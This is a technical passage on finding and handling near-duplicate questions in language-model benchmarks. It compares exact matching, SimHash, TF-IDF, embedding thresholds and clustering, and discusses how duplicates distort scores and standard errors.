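Exact matching finds questions that are identical once a program has removed differences in case, spacing and punctuation. Even independent writers produce such copies. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to write 35 questions each and kept all 420. One author then read them all and found 11 questions that two or more models had written word for word, which made 22 surplus copies. Five models, for example, had asked for the capital of Australia. The same author also found 36 groups of questions that set the same task in different words, including seven versions of how to change a flat tyre. The set contained 346 distinct tasks, so 74 questions were surplus. Exact matching would have caught 22 of them, a recall of 30% measured against the author's reading.

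Hashing can find duplicates that exact matching misses because of small edits. A hash function turns a text into a short code. With most hash functions, changing one letter changes the whole code, but a method called SimHash gives similar texts similar codes. It splits the text into overlapping fragments, such as every pair of neighbouring characters, and turns each fragment into a row of ones and zeros. For each position, it adds 1 for every row with a one there and subtracts 1 for every row with a zero. The final code has a one wherever the total is positive. Editing one word affects only a few fragments, so most totals keep their sign and most of the code stays the same.

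In *Cookie-Bench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used exact matching and SimHash to remove duplicates from a pool of 1,000 requests for web pages, leaving 965. They linked any two requests whose SimHash codes differed in fewer than three bits.

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) compares questions by the words they share. A word's weight in a question rises with how often it occurs there and falls with the number of questions in the pool that contain it, so rare words count more. Each question becomes a list of weights, and cosine similarity compares the lists just as it compares embeddings. Haas and colleagues used TF-IDF in SimpleQA to find eight questions about the codes of India's Regional Transport Offices, which share several rare words, and seven about the season and episode of a scene in *South Park*. An earlier check with embeddings had missed both groups.

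For Cookie-Bench, Yang and colleagues applied TF-IDF to character fragments, so that "drill" also matches "drilling". They expected it to catch synonyms too, but synonyms with different spellings share few fragments, as do a request and its translation. This step removed one more request, leaving 964. They preferred TF-IDF to neural embeddings because it runs offline on an ordinary processor, has no cost per request and gives stable results. Their tool also logs every merge, so a person can reverse a bad one. The released set has 1,000 requests again because they made further changes during expert review and kept some duplicates as controls for their topic labels.

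Word-overlap measures can produce false matches on short questions. Margalit and colleagues first used a matching function that ignored words outside the overlap, so a short question got a perfect score whenever a longer one contained all its words. This function matched a question about the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 with the sum "8 + 8 ÷ 2 + 2" and raised the number of apparent matches with MMLU from 1 to 17.

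Embeddings can match questions that share hardly any words, but they also give high similarity scores to distinct questions on the same topic. This causes most of the problems with thresholds.

A builder can also ask a language model whether two questions test the same thing. FLAME, the question-writing system described in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, does something similar while generating questions. The model's prompt includes every question already accepted from the same textbook chapter and an instruction not to write another that a person could solve by the same mental steps, even if the numbers and setting differ. Comparing every pair of finished questions takes more computation, because 1,000 questions form 499,500 pairs. A builder can first use embeddings to shortlist pairs, as *Physics-R1* did before using an LLM judge.

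### Greedy removal and clustering

A similarity score applies to a pair, so the builder still needs a procedure for deciding which questions to keep. The simplest is greedy removal, which FLAME uses:

1. Put the questions in some order and keep the first.
2. Compare the next question with every question kept so far.
3. Drop it if its highest similarity to any of them is above the threshold, and otherwise keep it.
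4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no questions are left.

The alternative is to form clusters first and then keep one question from each. Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, did this with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, and *YourBench* describes the same approach:

1. Turn each similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1. A threshold of 0.85 becomes a maximum distance of 0.15.
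2. For each question, count the questions within that distance, including itself. If the count reaches a chosen minimum, call it a core question.
3. Put core questions that lie within the maximum distance of each other in the same cluster, then add any other questions within that distance of a core question.
4. Keep all remaining questions as outliers.
5. From each cluster, keep only the medoid, the question with the smallest total distance to the others.

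The two procedures can give different results from the same scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and three questions have these similarities: A–B 0.88, B–C 0.87 and A–C 0.70. If greedy removal starts with A, it drops B and keeps C, because C is compared only with A. It also keeps A and C if it starts with C, but it keeps only B if it starts with B. Greedy removal therefore keeps two questions in four of the six possible orders and one question in the other two.

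Clustering with a minimum of one or two questions gives the same result whatever order the questions are in. B links A to C, so all three form one cluster. The total distance to the other two questions is 0.42 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.43 for C, so the builder keeps B and removes A and C, even though the similarity between A and C is only 0.70, well below the threshold. In a large pool, such chains can join questions that have very little in common. A lower threshold creates more links and so longer chains, which matters for PetroBench because it formed clusters at 50%.

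The result also depends on which questions the code compares. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for image captions, removed the later question of any pair above the threshold. If the program compares each question only with those it has kept, this is greedy removal. If it compares every pair in the original pool, it can remove more. For example, when questions A, B and C appear in that order and B resembles both A and C, but A and C don't resemble each other, greedy removal drops only B. Comparing every pair also drops C because it resembles B, even though B has been removed.

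The important setting in DBSCAN is the minimum in step 2, which defaults to five in scikit-learn, the software library that Hosseini and colleagues used. At five, a question and three exact copies would all count as outliers and stay in the benchmark. Hosseini and colleagues don't give their minimum, but they got 1,077 clusters from 1,298 questions, which is possible only if most clusters contained a single question. They must have lowered the minimum or counted outliers as clusters.

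Builders also differ in which copy they keep. YourBench keeps the medoid, which is the most typical question in its cluster but not necessarily the best written, and weights it in proportion to the cluster's size. CapProbe keeps whichever question came first, because people check all the remaining questions later. To keep the benchmark difficult, Haas and colleagues chose at random among the similar questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Models also appear to fail a question when its answer key is wrong, so this rule favours a faulty copy over a sound one. To catch such cases, Haas and colleagues later compared sources and corrected or removed questions with conflicting answers.

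### The thresholds that builders used

The table lists the benchmarks in order of their lowest threshold for embeddings. Cookie-Bench comes last because it used only TF-IDF. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for harmful social behaviour with 969 messages to a chatbot. Real users wrote 322 of them, and language models adapted the other 647 from real messages. The table's figures for EUDAIMONIA are for the 322 messages written by users.

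| Benchmark | Embedding model or measure | Text compared | Threshold | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PetroBench | Not named | Question | 0.50 | Flagged only, no count |
| Long-form medical questions | text-embedding-3-large | Question | 0.75 | 1,298 to 1,077 |
| SimpleQA Verified, first pass | Gemini Embeddings | Question | 0.77 | 3,095 to 2,871 |
| SimpleQA Verified, second pass | TF-IDF | Question | 0.40, then manual review | 2,871 to 2,664 |
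| EUDAIMONIA | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | User's message | 0.85 | 1,047 to 368, including exact copies |
| CapProbe, across an image | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Question and all options | 0.90 | 50,902 to 47,634 |
| CapProbe, within one region of an image | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Question and all options | 0.85 | 47,634 to 39,127 |
| FLAME | text-embedding-3-small | Question and correct answer | 0.90 | 151 removed, 1,854 left |
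| YourBench | Sentence-BERT or similar | Question | 0.90 | No count |
| Cookie-Bench | TF-IDF on characters | Request | 0.85 | 965 to 964 |

The numbers of items removed are hard to compare across benchmarks. Near-duplicate removal appears to have cut EUDAIMONIA's pool of messages by almost two thirds, but its builders had searched separately for ten kinds of harmful behaviour, so the same message could enter the pool several times. The paper doesn't separate the merging of these repeated entries from the removal of near-duplicates.

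The largest cut in building SimpleQA Verified came before any similarity check. Haas and colleagues allowed only one question per source page, which reduced the set from 4,326 questions to 3,095. This rule needs no threshold or embedding model, and it limits how much of the benchmark can come from one writer's favourite source. It also removes more than duplicates, since two questions from the same page may test different facts.

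CapProbe uses two similarity thresholds to remove near-duplicate questions. The threshold across a whole photograph is 0.90, because two chairs in one photograph will produce similar questions about different objects. Within a single region, similar questions are more likely to be about the same object, so the threshold is 0.85. The within-region check accounted for 8,507 of the 11,775 removals.

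Most builders who explain their threshold chose it by looking at examples. Hosseini and colleagues tried several values and read the resulting clusters, looking for ones that were neither too narrow nor too broad. Huang, Yan and colleagues checked a sample by hand. Haas and colleagues report that 0.77 "works well". These are sensible ways to begin, but without a count of right and wrong decisions, nobody can tell how much worse a threshold of 0.80 or 0.70 would have been.

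### Why a threshold does not carry over

Each embedding model has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.75 with one model is not necessarily stricter than 0.90 with another. To interpret a score, the builder needs to know what ordinary, distinct questions score with the same model.

Embedding models also differ in how well they separate duplicates from other pairs. *MTEB* (2022), a comparison of these models, includes a set of technical-support questions with known duplicates, on which the models scored between 37 and 96 out of 100. The score measures how consistently a model ranks true duplicates above other pairs, whatever the threshold, so no threshold would have worked well for the weakest models. Scores on one kind of text also didn't reliably predict scores on another. One model scored 87 on the support questions and 48 on matching tweets, while a second scored 37 and 56. Embedding models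 have changed a great deal since 2022, but the same test is still worth running on new ones.

Using the same model and threshold for every subject, FLAME removed 13% of its corporate finance questions, 7% of those on personal finance and 3% of those on machine learning. The corporate finance set may have contained more repetition, since all 800 candidates came from one textbook, while the 1,060 on machine learning came from three. Or finance questions may share more vocabulary, in which case the filter removed some that were distinct. Reading a sample of the removed pairs would have shown which explanation was right.

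A third influence is which text the builder embeds. Including the answer options can raise the similarity of two questions that share the same options and lower it for two whose options differ. A threshold chosen for questions alone may therefore be wrong once the options are included.

The word "similarity" also needs checking, because papers use it for different measures. Hosseini and colleagues used an 85% threshold in an earlier step to confirm that a model's spelling corrections had not altered a question too much. That threshold measured matching characters, so it is not comparable to a cosine similarity of 0.85. In PetroBench, Wang and colleagues give their 50% threshold without naming an embedding model or a formula, so another builder could not apply the same rule.

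### Numbers, names and negations

Changing one word in a question can change its answer while leaving its embedding almost unchanged. Margalit and colleagues give examples from a search for overlap between their 420 questions and three public benchmarks. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model that EUDAIMONIA's check also uses.

| Pair of questions | Similarity | Relation |
|---|---|---|
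| "What causes seasons on Earth?" and a multiple-choice version | 0.894 | Same fact |
| Two trains approaching each other, and two moving apart at other speeds | 0.865 | Same setting, different calculation |
| The largest planet, and the largest moon | 0.829 | Different answers |
| Mitosis, and meiosis | 0.772 | Different processes |
| The winner of the 2024 US presidential election, and of the 2032 one | 0.753 | The second has no answer yet |

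No single cut-off sorts these pairs correctly. Another pair about the cause of the seasons scored 0.806, less than the pair about the planet and the moon. A threshold of 0.85 would miss the seasons pair and treat the trains as duplicates, while one of 0.80 would catch it but wrongly link the planet with the moon. The election questions differ in only one number, but one asks for a fact and the other tests whether a model admits that it cannot know the answer. Their embedding similarity was below 0.85, but their TF-IDF similarity was 0.837, above the limit of 0.80 that Margalit and colleagues had set for that measure.

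Two questions that differ only in their numbers may be duplicates, depending on the subject. Finding the average speed of a car that covers 120 km in 2 hours and of one that covers 180 km in 3 hours both test dividing distance by time. In a history question, however, changing the date usually means testing a different fact. An automatic rule that treats all numbers alike will therefore be wrong for one subject or the other.

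SimpleQA has 119 questions on the founding of Colombian municipalities, which make up 2.7% of the set and differ mainly in the name of the place. Haas and colleagues' embedding check kept one about Tipacoque and removed others about Motavita and Turbo. Strictly speaking, these are not near-duplicates, because knowing when Tipacoque became a municipality doesn't help with Turbo. Haas and colleagues removed them because they wanted a benchmark about many subjects, and so many questions on one narrow subject gave it too much influence. That is a good reason, but it calls for a different threshold from removing only repeated facts, which would leave all 119 questions in place. To balance subjects, a builder could instead set a maximum number of questions per topic, which is easier to explain than a similarity score.

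*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) describes test pairs for programs that detect duplicate questions. In some pairs, a single word changes the meaning, as when "Can I feed my dog cereal?" is paired with the same question about a snake. In others, an added word should make no difference, as when "truly" is added to a question about whether a monkey is on a table. Further tests change a name or a place, which should leave the program's decision the same if the change is in both questions, but should make duplicates into non-duplicates if it is in only one. A benchmark builder could write such pairs for any subject in an afternoon, and they would show which changes the embedding model detects.

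Negation is easier to handle with a rule. The question "What is an example of a metal?" has seven different words, and its opposite, "What is not an example of a metal?", has the same seven plus "not". Their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the total number of different words across both questions, is 7/8, or 0.875. *Unsupervised Question Duplicate and Related Questions Detection in e-learning platforms* (2023) describes a system that uses this measure along with key phrases, then rejects a match if only one of the questions contains a negation. The check takes little computation, but it depends on a list of standard expressions, so it would not separate a question about the largest planet from one about the smallest, or a question about permeable rock from one about impermeable rock.

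### Different words, same reasoning

The opposite failure, keeping two questions that test the same method, is harder to see because the questions don't look alike. Suppose one question asks how long two pumps need to fill a tank together, and another asks how long two painters need to paint a wall together. Both require the solver to add two rates, but an embedding model may place the first near other questions about pumps and the second near questions about decorating.

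Margalit and colleagues found the most repetition among reasoning and logic questions. Their reader judged 38% of these redundant, compared with 23% of factual questions, 8% of those on current events and 2% of creative ones. Models tend to reuse a few classic puzzles, such as the one about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes, which six of the twelve models produced word for word. The reader counted questions as duplicates only if they had the same answer, which would exclude a widget puzzle with new numbers, so repeated reasoning may be more common than these figures suggest.

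FLAME's instruction to avoid the same mental steps targets this kind of repetition. Its effect is hard to measure because questions the model never wrote leave no record. The embedding filter still removed 151 questions, so either the instruction did not prevent all repetition or the filter removed some distinct questions. Experts then read every remaining question in a random tenth of the chapters and found no duplicates or near-duplicates within any of those chapters. This is better evidence than most builders offer, but it does not cover repetition between chapters, which neither the instruction nor the filter covered either. For instance, a chapter on regression and one on classification could both contain a question about the effect of the same penalty term.

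### Comparing the answers as well

Similarly worded questions can often be told apart by their answers. "What is the largest planet?" and "What is the largest moon?" differ by one word, but their answers are Jupiter and Ganymede. FLAME therefore embeds each question together with its correct answer, which should move the embeddings of such pairs further apart. The effect will be small when the question is long and the answer is a single word or number.

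CapProbe embeds the question with all four options. This helps when the options are specific to the question, but the embedding does not show which option is correct. Two questions with similar wording and the same options can have a similarity score of almost 1 even when the correct answer is A for one and C for the other. Margalit and colleagues left the options out of their comparison because the wrong ones dilute the information in the question. Neither team reports testing the other approach.

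Huang, Yan and colleagues dealt with the missing key by having CapProbe keep both of two similar questions when their correct answers differ. This rule would keep both the planet question and the moon question, and both the metal question and its opposite. It would also keep almost all of SimpleQA's municipality questions, because most of the places have different founding dates.

Two questions with different answers can still test the same fact. "Drilling mud carries rock cuttings to the surface" is true and "Drilling mud does not carry rock cuttings to the surface" is false, but anyone who knows one answer knows the other. Matching answers are also very weak evidence that two true/false questions test the same thing, because half of all such questions may have the answer "true". For a benchmark like PetroBench, which includes many true/false questions, a builder would need to compare the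 underlying statements instead of the answers.

One of the keys may also be wrong. If two copies of the same question have the keys B and D, CapProbe's rule keeps both, and at least one is faulty. CapProbe's annotators later checked every question, so they could have caught the error. A builder with no such check should have a person review every pair with nearly identical wording but different keys. There will be few such pairs, and each is either two distinct questions or a mistake worth correcting.

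### Planted copies and nearest neighbours

Calibration means finding out what the scores mean for a particular model and set of questions before choosing a threshold. One way is to plant duplicates and see whether the check finds them. Margalit and colleagues copied five questions from each of the three benchmarks into their own set. All 15 had a similarity of 1.000, which confirmed that the program worked. However, an exact copy has the same embedding as the original, so this score was to be expected, and the test does not show that the check would find a reworded duplicate.

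A more useful set would contain reworded copies, calculations repeated with new numbers and, if the pool is multilingual, translations. It would also contain pairs that the check should keep, such as questions that differ only in one name or negation. If the builder plants 50 reworded copies and the check finds 35, its estimated recall for such copies is 70%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The estimate applies only to duplicates like the planted ones, and a language model used to write them may make milder changes than a real exam board would.

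The second method is to look at how close each question is to its nearest neighbour, the most similar other question in the set. Margalit and colleagues measured this for the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Median similarity to nearest neighbour | 95th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.641 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 0.522 | 0.807 | 0.962 |
| GSM8K | 0.628 | 0.745 | 0.959 |

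By these figures, a threshold of 0.77 would flag fewer than 5% of the questions in GSM8K but more than 5% of those in TruthfulQA. A threshold of 0.50 would flag more than half of each benchmark. If PetroBench's unnamed measure has a similar scale, its 50% threshold would send most open-ended questions to the specialists, whether or not they were duplicates. Questions from a single industry are probably even more similar to each other than those in a general benchmark.

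The 95th percentile for MMLU is 0.985, so at least one question in twenty has a neighbour at least that similar. Margalit and colleagues attribute this to nearly identical questions in overlapping subjects. They compared the questions without their answer options, so general wording such as "Which of the following is true?" may also have contributed, because such questions match even when their options differ.

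Margalit and colleagues used nearest-neighbour similarity to help check whether the models had merely reproduced public benchmarks. More than 90% of the generated questions were less similar to anything in a benchmark than a typical question in that benchmark was to its own nearest neighbour. This comparison needs no threshold. Choosing a threshold for removal is harder, because the distribution shows only how unusual a score is, and someone has to read the pairs to tell whether they are duplicates. Margalit and colleagues read every pair that their rules marked as a likely or possible duplicate. Of the five likely duplicates, one was an exact copy and another, the seasons question, tested the same fact in other words, so the precision was at most two out of five.

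### Duplicates that the checks missed

Precision is relatively easy to estimate, since a builder only has to read the pairs that score above the threshold. *Physics-R1* came close to this, but used an LLM judge instead of people to sort its high-scoring pairs. Estimating recall requires knowing how many duplicates scored below the threshold, and none of the builders in the table reports recall.

Some reports give enough information to put a rough upper limit on the share of near-duplicates that a check found. Haas and colleagues removed 224 questions with embeddings and then another 207 with TF-IDF and manual review. If all 431 were too similar by the builders' own standard, the embedding check found 52% of them. Any others that both checks missed would lower that figure. The embedding check therefore let through about as many unwanted questions as it removed, even though its threshold of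 0.77 looks strict beside the others in the table.

For EUDAIMONIA, people reviewed the remaining 368 messages and cut them to 322. They removed some that were not in English and some that were too similar to others, but Huang, Zhu and colleagues don't say how many of each. The 0.85 threshold therefore missed some duplicates, but the number is unknown.

CapProbe's annotators checked 26,062 questions and deleted 412, and redundancy was just one of the possible reasons for deletion. The low count is weak evidence that few duplicates remained, because three people did the work in about 200 hours, or about 28 seconds per question. In that time they had to look at the image, check the answer, judge the wording and options, and decide whether any of the roughly 70 other questions about the same image covered the same fact. They could easily have overlooked a reworded duplicate.

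A random sample of low-scoring pairs is not much help either, because duplicates are rare among them. Suppose a check on 1,000 questions flags 300 pairs, of which 240 are duplicates. If a reader examines 1,000 of the other 499,200 pairs at random and finds one duplicate, the best estimate is that the check missed about 500, giving it a recall of only 32%. If the reader had found none, the estimated recall would be 100%, so the result depends on a single pair. It is more efficient to sample most heavily just below the threshold, where duplicates are more common, and then weight the results by the number of pairs in each range.

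Reading a whole set of a few hundred questions, as one of the authors did for *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, avoids the sampling problem. Margalit and colleagues published the reader's labels with their data, but used embeddings only to compare the questions with public benchmarks. Using the same embedding model to compare the 420 questions with each other would show how many of the 52 reworded duplicates it finds at each threshold, and how many distinct questions it would also remove. A second person should check the labels first, because the only reader was one of the authors.

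## Statistical studies of what duplicates do to results

Duplicates left in a benchmark give one topic extra weight in the average, which can raise or lower a model's score. They also make the score look more certain than it is, because ten versions of one question provide less information about a model than ten unrelated questions would. Deleting the copies solves both problems but loses some information. A tester can sometimes keep them and correct the calculation instead.

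### Extra weight in the average

How much a group of duplicates changes a model's score depends on the group's share of the benchmark and on the gap between the model's accuracy on the group and on the other questions. If a model answers only 20% of SimpleQA's 119 municipality questions correctly but 55% of the rest, its score is 54.0%, a point lower than it would be without them. The group would not affect the score of a model that did equally well on both.

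Haas and colleagues recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each step of their screening. It fell from 55.1 to 54.3 when they allowed only one question per source page. The two similarity checks then removed 14% of the remaining questions, and the score rose to 54.4. This small change may combine two larger, opposing ones, because their preference for hard questions would tend to lower the score. They report these scores for only one model, so the effect on rankings is unknown.

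In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) grouped the questions in four benchmarks by which models did well on them, then recalculated the scores with different weights within the groups or with one question from each. Some models moved five places in the rankings. With 100,000 sets of random weights, scores on three of the benchmarks changed by up to 10%. However, random weights would change scores by roughly that much on any benchmark of about 1,200 questions, even one with no duplicates. The experiment shows that close rankings depend on the weights, but not that duplicates cause the changes.

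### Clustered standard errors and the design effect

The usual standard error treats every question as a separate draw from all the questions the builder could have asked. For questions that come in groups, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the usual standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the model's scores on questions i and j, and s̄ is its average score. The sum (Σ) includes every pair of different questions in the same group twice.

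Suppose a model scores 70%. A pair of questions it answers correctly adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the sum, and a pair it answers incorrectly adds 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A pair with one right and one wrong answer subtracts 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the results within groups are unrelated, these amounts cancel out on average and the standard error hardly changes. If all the questions in a group succeed or fail together, the group counts as a single question.

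A simpler formula helps with planning. It comes from survey research, where interviewing ten people in one village is cheaper than interviewing ten in different villages but gives less information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The number of questions in each group is m. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if questions in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance, so the standard error is multiplied by its square root. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated questions that would provide as much information.

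If a benchmark has 1,000 questions in groups of 10, and scores within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The benchmark then provides as much information as 1,000 / 3.7 ≈ 270 unrelated questions. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval widens from about ±2.8 to ±5.5 points.

When groups differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the average size for m. This can greatly understate the design effect for duplicates, which often consist of one large group among many single questions. If the municipalities were SimpleQA's only group, the average group size would be 1.03, and with a correlation of 0.3 the design effect would be 1.01. Miller's formula, which counts the actual pairs, would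 give about 1.97. A better value for m is the size of the group each question belongs to, averaged over all questions. In this example it is 4.2, which gives the correct design effect.

### How large the effect is in practice

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which repeats school maths problems with new names and numbers, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects.

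| Benchmark | What a group shares | Correlation ρ | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | Reading passage | about 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from 2 projects | Software project | 0.04 | 1.25 times |
| MGSM | Problem, in ten languages | about 0.3 | 1.9 times |
| DROP | Reading passage | about 0.5 | 3 times |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 versions of 10 problems | Problem template | 0.74 | 3.5 times |
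| DiagnosticIQ | Maintenance rule | 0.90 | about 6 times |

The correlations for Miller's three benchmarks are estimated from the increase, assuming groups of equal size. They show that sharing a source can matter very little or a great deal. DiagnosticIQ's thousands of questions carry only as much information as about 130 independent questions, so accounting for shared sources widens the 95% interval for a model scoring 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. DiagnosticIQ compared the closest pairs of leading models rule by rule and found no statistically significant differences.

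Qiu had a small maths model answer the GSM-Symbolic questions, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 from the results. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each question came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten versions each. In the second case, the usual 95% intervals contained the score on the full pool only 51% of the time. By the design-effect formula, going from five to ten versions per template reduces the standard error by only about 2%.

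Corrections calculated from the benchmark's own results can fail when there are few groups. One such method resamples whole groups and measures how much the score varies. Its 95% intervals contained the right score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one, since a single group gives no information about how groups differ. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups. Qiu instead estimated the correlation ρ from other questions or from earlier models' results and widened the intervals accordingly, which restored coverage for grouped questions to 93–98%. However, ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so an old estimate may not suit a new model.

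### Why subjects are not duplicates

The same formula can be applied to any grouping, including school subjects, but the result then means something different. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined ten leading open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala called two models next to each other in the ranking unresolved if the benchmark had too few questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size at the 5% significance level. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved when Kotawala treated every question as separate, and six were unresolved after a correction for subject.

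Because both models in a pair answered the same questions, the correlation within subjects was calculated on the difference between their results. Its median across the nine pairs was only 0.001, but subjects averaged 859 questions, so even that nearly doubled the variance. For the models in fourth and fifth place, which were 6.6 points apart, the correlation was 0.036 because much of the gap came from a few subjects. Allowing for this correlation raised the number of questions needed to confirm the gap from 432 to 13,621.

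Even when two physics questions test entirely different facts, their results correlate slightly because a model may be better at physics than at law. Deleting one question would not change that. Whether Kotawala's correction is needed depends on how the builder chose the groups, and *GYROval* cites the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues on this point. If a new edition of MMLU-Pro would cover the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, differences between subjects add no uncertainty to the score. The correction is right for someone who wants to know whether the ranking would hold with other subjects. Duplicates do add uncertainty because a new edition would probably repeat different facts, from other templates or other writers' favourite sources.

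Qiu tested this with MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by treating each combination of subject and difficulty as a group. The correlation was 0.40, and when each draw took all the problems from 12 of the 35 groups, the score varied almost three times as much. When every draw had the same mix of groups, the extra variation disappeared and the usual intervals were, if anything, too wide. A high correlation therefore does not prove duplication. Kotawala's result also changed with the grouping, as nine pairs were unresolved with four groups based on difficulty, but only four pairs with random groups.

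### Similar text and similar results

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, measured two kinds of redundancy between questions to shrink benchmarks with a method called EssenceBench. Two questions are textually redundant if they have similar wording or meaning, as measured by their embeddings. They are behaviourally redundant if each model tends to get both right or both wrong.

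Different pairs of GSM8K questions scored highest on the two similarity measures. The two questions with the most similar text are both about the lockers of Timothy, Zack and Peter. One gives the size of the largest locker and asks for the smallest, and the other does the reverse. In the pair with the most similar results, one question asks how many gold and silver coins two people have, and the other asks for a test score based on the percentage of correct answers in each part. Wang and colleagues call the measures complementary and remove a question if either measure is too high.

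Ailem and colleagues tested whether questions with similar text produce similar results across models. They found a clear relationship in only one of their four benchmarks, which tests news summarisation. In another, which tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from a second, the wording of the questions did not predict the results, but annotators' notes on why a model had failed did. Several notes mentioned arithmetic, for example, so questions about different events could be hard for the same reason. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, compared whole tasks instead of single questions. Ten models tended to rank similarly on tasks with similar content, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.52.

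Similar results on two questions are weak evidence that they are duplicates. If half the models tested are strong enough to answer both a chemistry question and a history question, and the other half fail both, the results correlate perfectly. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average across 18 image-and-text benchmarks, a random half of the questions ranked the models almost as the full set did. Predicting the scores themselves took more than 90% of the questions. Ranking the 50 weakest models took fewer questions than ranking the 50 strongest, so the apparent redundancy depends partly on which models are tested. A benchmark builder who deletes questions because their results are similar may lose some that would separate the next generation of models.

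### SMART filtering and later work

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) was an early attempt to shrink published benchmarks by removing uninformative questions. After removing exact copies and a few unusual subsets, its authors applied three filters:

- **Easy questions:** seven open models all answered correctly with more than 80% confidence. A random tenth of these stayed in.
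- **Contaminated questions:** all seven models picked the right option with the same confidence without seeing the question, which suggested that it had been in their training data.
- **Similar questions:** the embeddings of the question and options were unusually close. The filter removed a random half of each group.

Filtering shrank the three benchmarks by 48% on average but hardly changed the rankings of 29 models. Most of the reduction came from easy questions. In ARC, a set of school science questions, 64% were easy and 13% were similar, and in MMLU the figures were 35% and about 3% to 5%. The researchers read 100 of the questions removed as similar and judged 93 to be similar.

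The stable rankings are weak evidence about duplicates, because the study didn't test the similarity filter separately. They also don't show that the filters removed the right questions, since Zhang and colleagues later found that a random half of a benchmark often preserves the ranking. SMART's own comparison with random deletion gives the filters only mixed support. It measured how closely scores matched ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The correlation was higher with SMART than with random deletion on ARC (0.85 against 0.77), but nearly the same on MMLU (0.78 against 0.77) and identical on CommonsenseQA (0.66).

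Removing easy questions also raises the share of faulty ones among those left. When seven models all agree with the answer key, the key is usually right, so this filter mostly removes sound questions. The researchers also tried to remove questions with wrong keys, but the results were unsatisfactory.

Wang and colleagues found that filtering GSM8K by text and results before selecting a subset made the subset's predictions of the full benchmark score more accurate, mainly when the subset was small. The full score includes any extra weight that duplicates give to a topic. The result therefore supports filtering as a way to save computing time, but it doesn't show that the filtered score is a better measure of ability.

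### Deleting, correcting or weighting

Deleting duplicates does not make a score more precise. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for a model that scores 70% on 100 groups of ten questions.

| Treatment | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 1,000, report the usual standard error | 1.4 (too small) | 1.4 (too small) |
| Keep all 1,000, report the clustered one | 2.8 | 4.4 |
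| Keep one question per group | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Deleting the 900 extra questions cuts the cost of each test by nine tenths. This loses almost no information if the correlation is 0.9, but it loses useful information if the correlation is 0.3. If the builder can get 900 unrelated questions, replacing the extra ones with those would be better than keeping or deleting them.

Builders should therefore delete accidental copies and close rewordings. They can often keep questions that share only a passage or a template, provided that testers correct the standard error. To make that correction possible, builders have to publish a group label for each question. PetroBench's builders had already grouped similar questions, so publishing the labels would have taken little extra work. Testers can then use software such as *evalci* (2026), which resamples whole groups. Many testers will report only the plain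 average, however, so builders have a practical reason to delete whatever they can spare.

A clustered standard error leaves the average unchanged, so a large group of duplicates still has extra weight. A tester can remove that extra weight without deleting questions by dividing each question's weight by the size of its group, so that ten versions of one question together count as one.

*YourBench* instead weights each question it keeps by the size of its group, which approximates the score on the full set with fewer questions. This makes sense if frequency reflects importance. If 40 of 1,000 customers ask how to reset a password, a test for a customer-service model should probably give that question 40 times the weight of one that a single customer asked. In YourBench, though, a group may be large only because several models wrote questions about the same passage. Heavy weights also make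 the score less stable. If one municipality question stood for all 119 in SimpleQA, a single answer would move the score by 2.7 points. With all 119 kept, a model that answered 40 of them correctly would get credit for 40. Keeping several questions from each large group and dividing the weight among them would reduce this problem.

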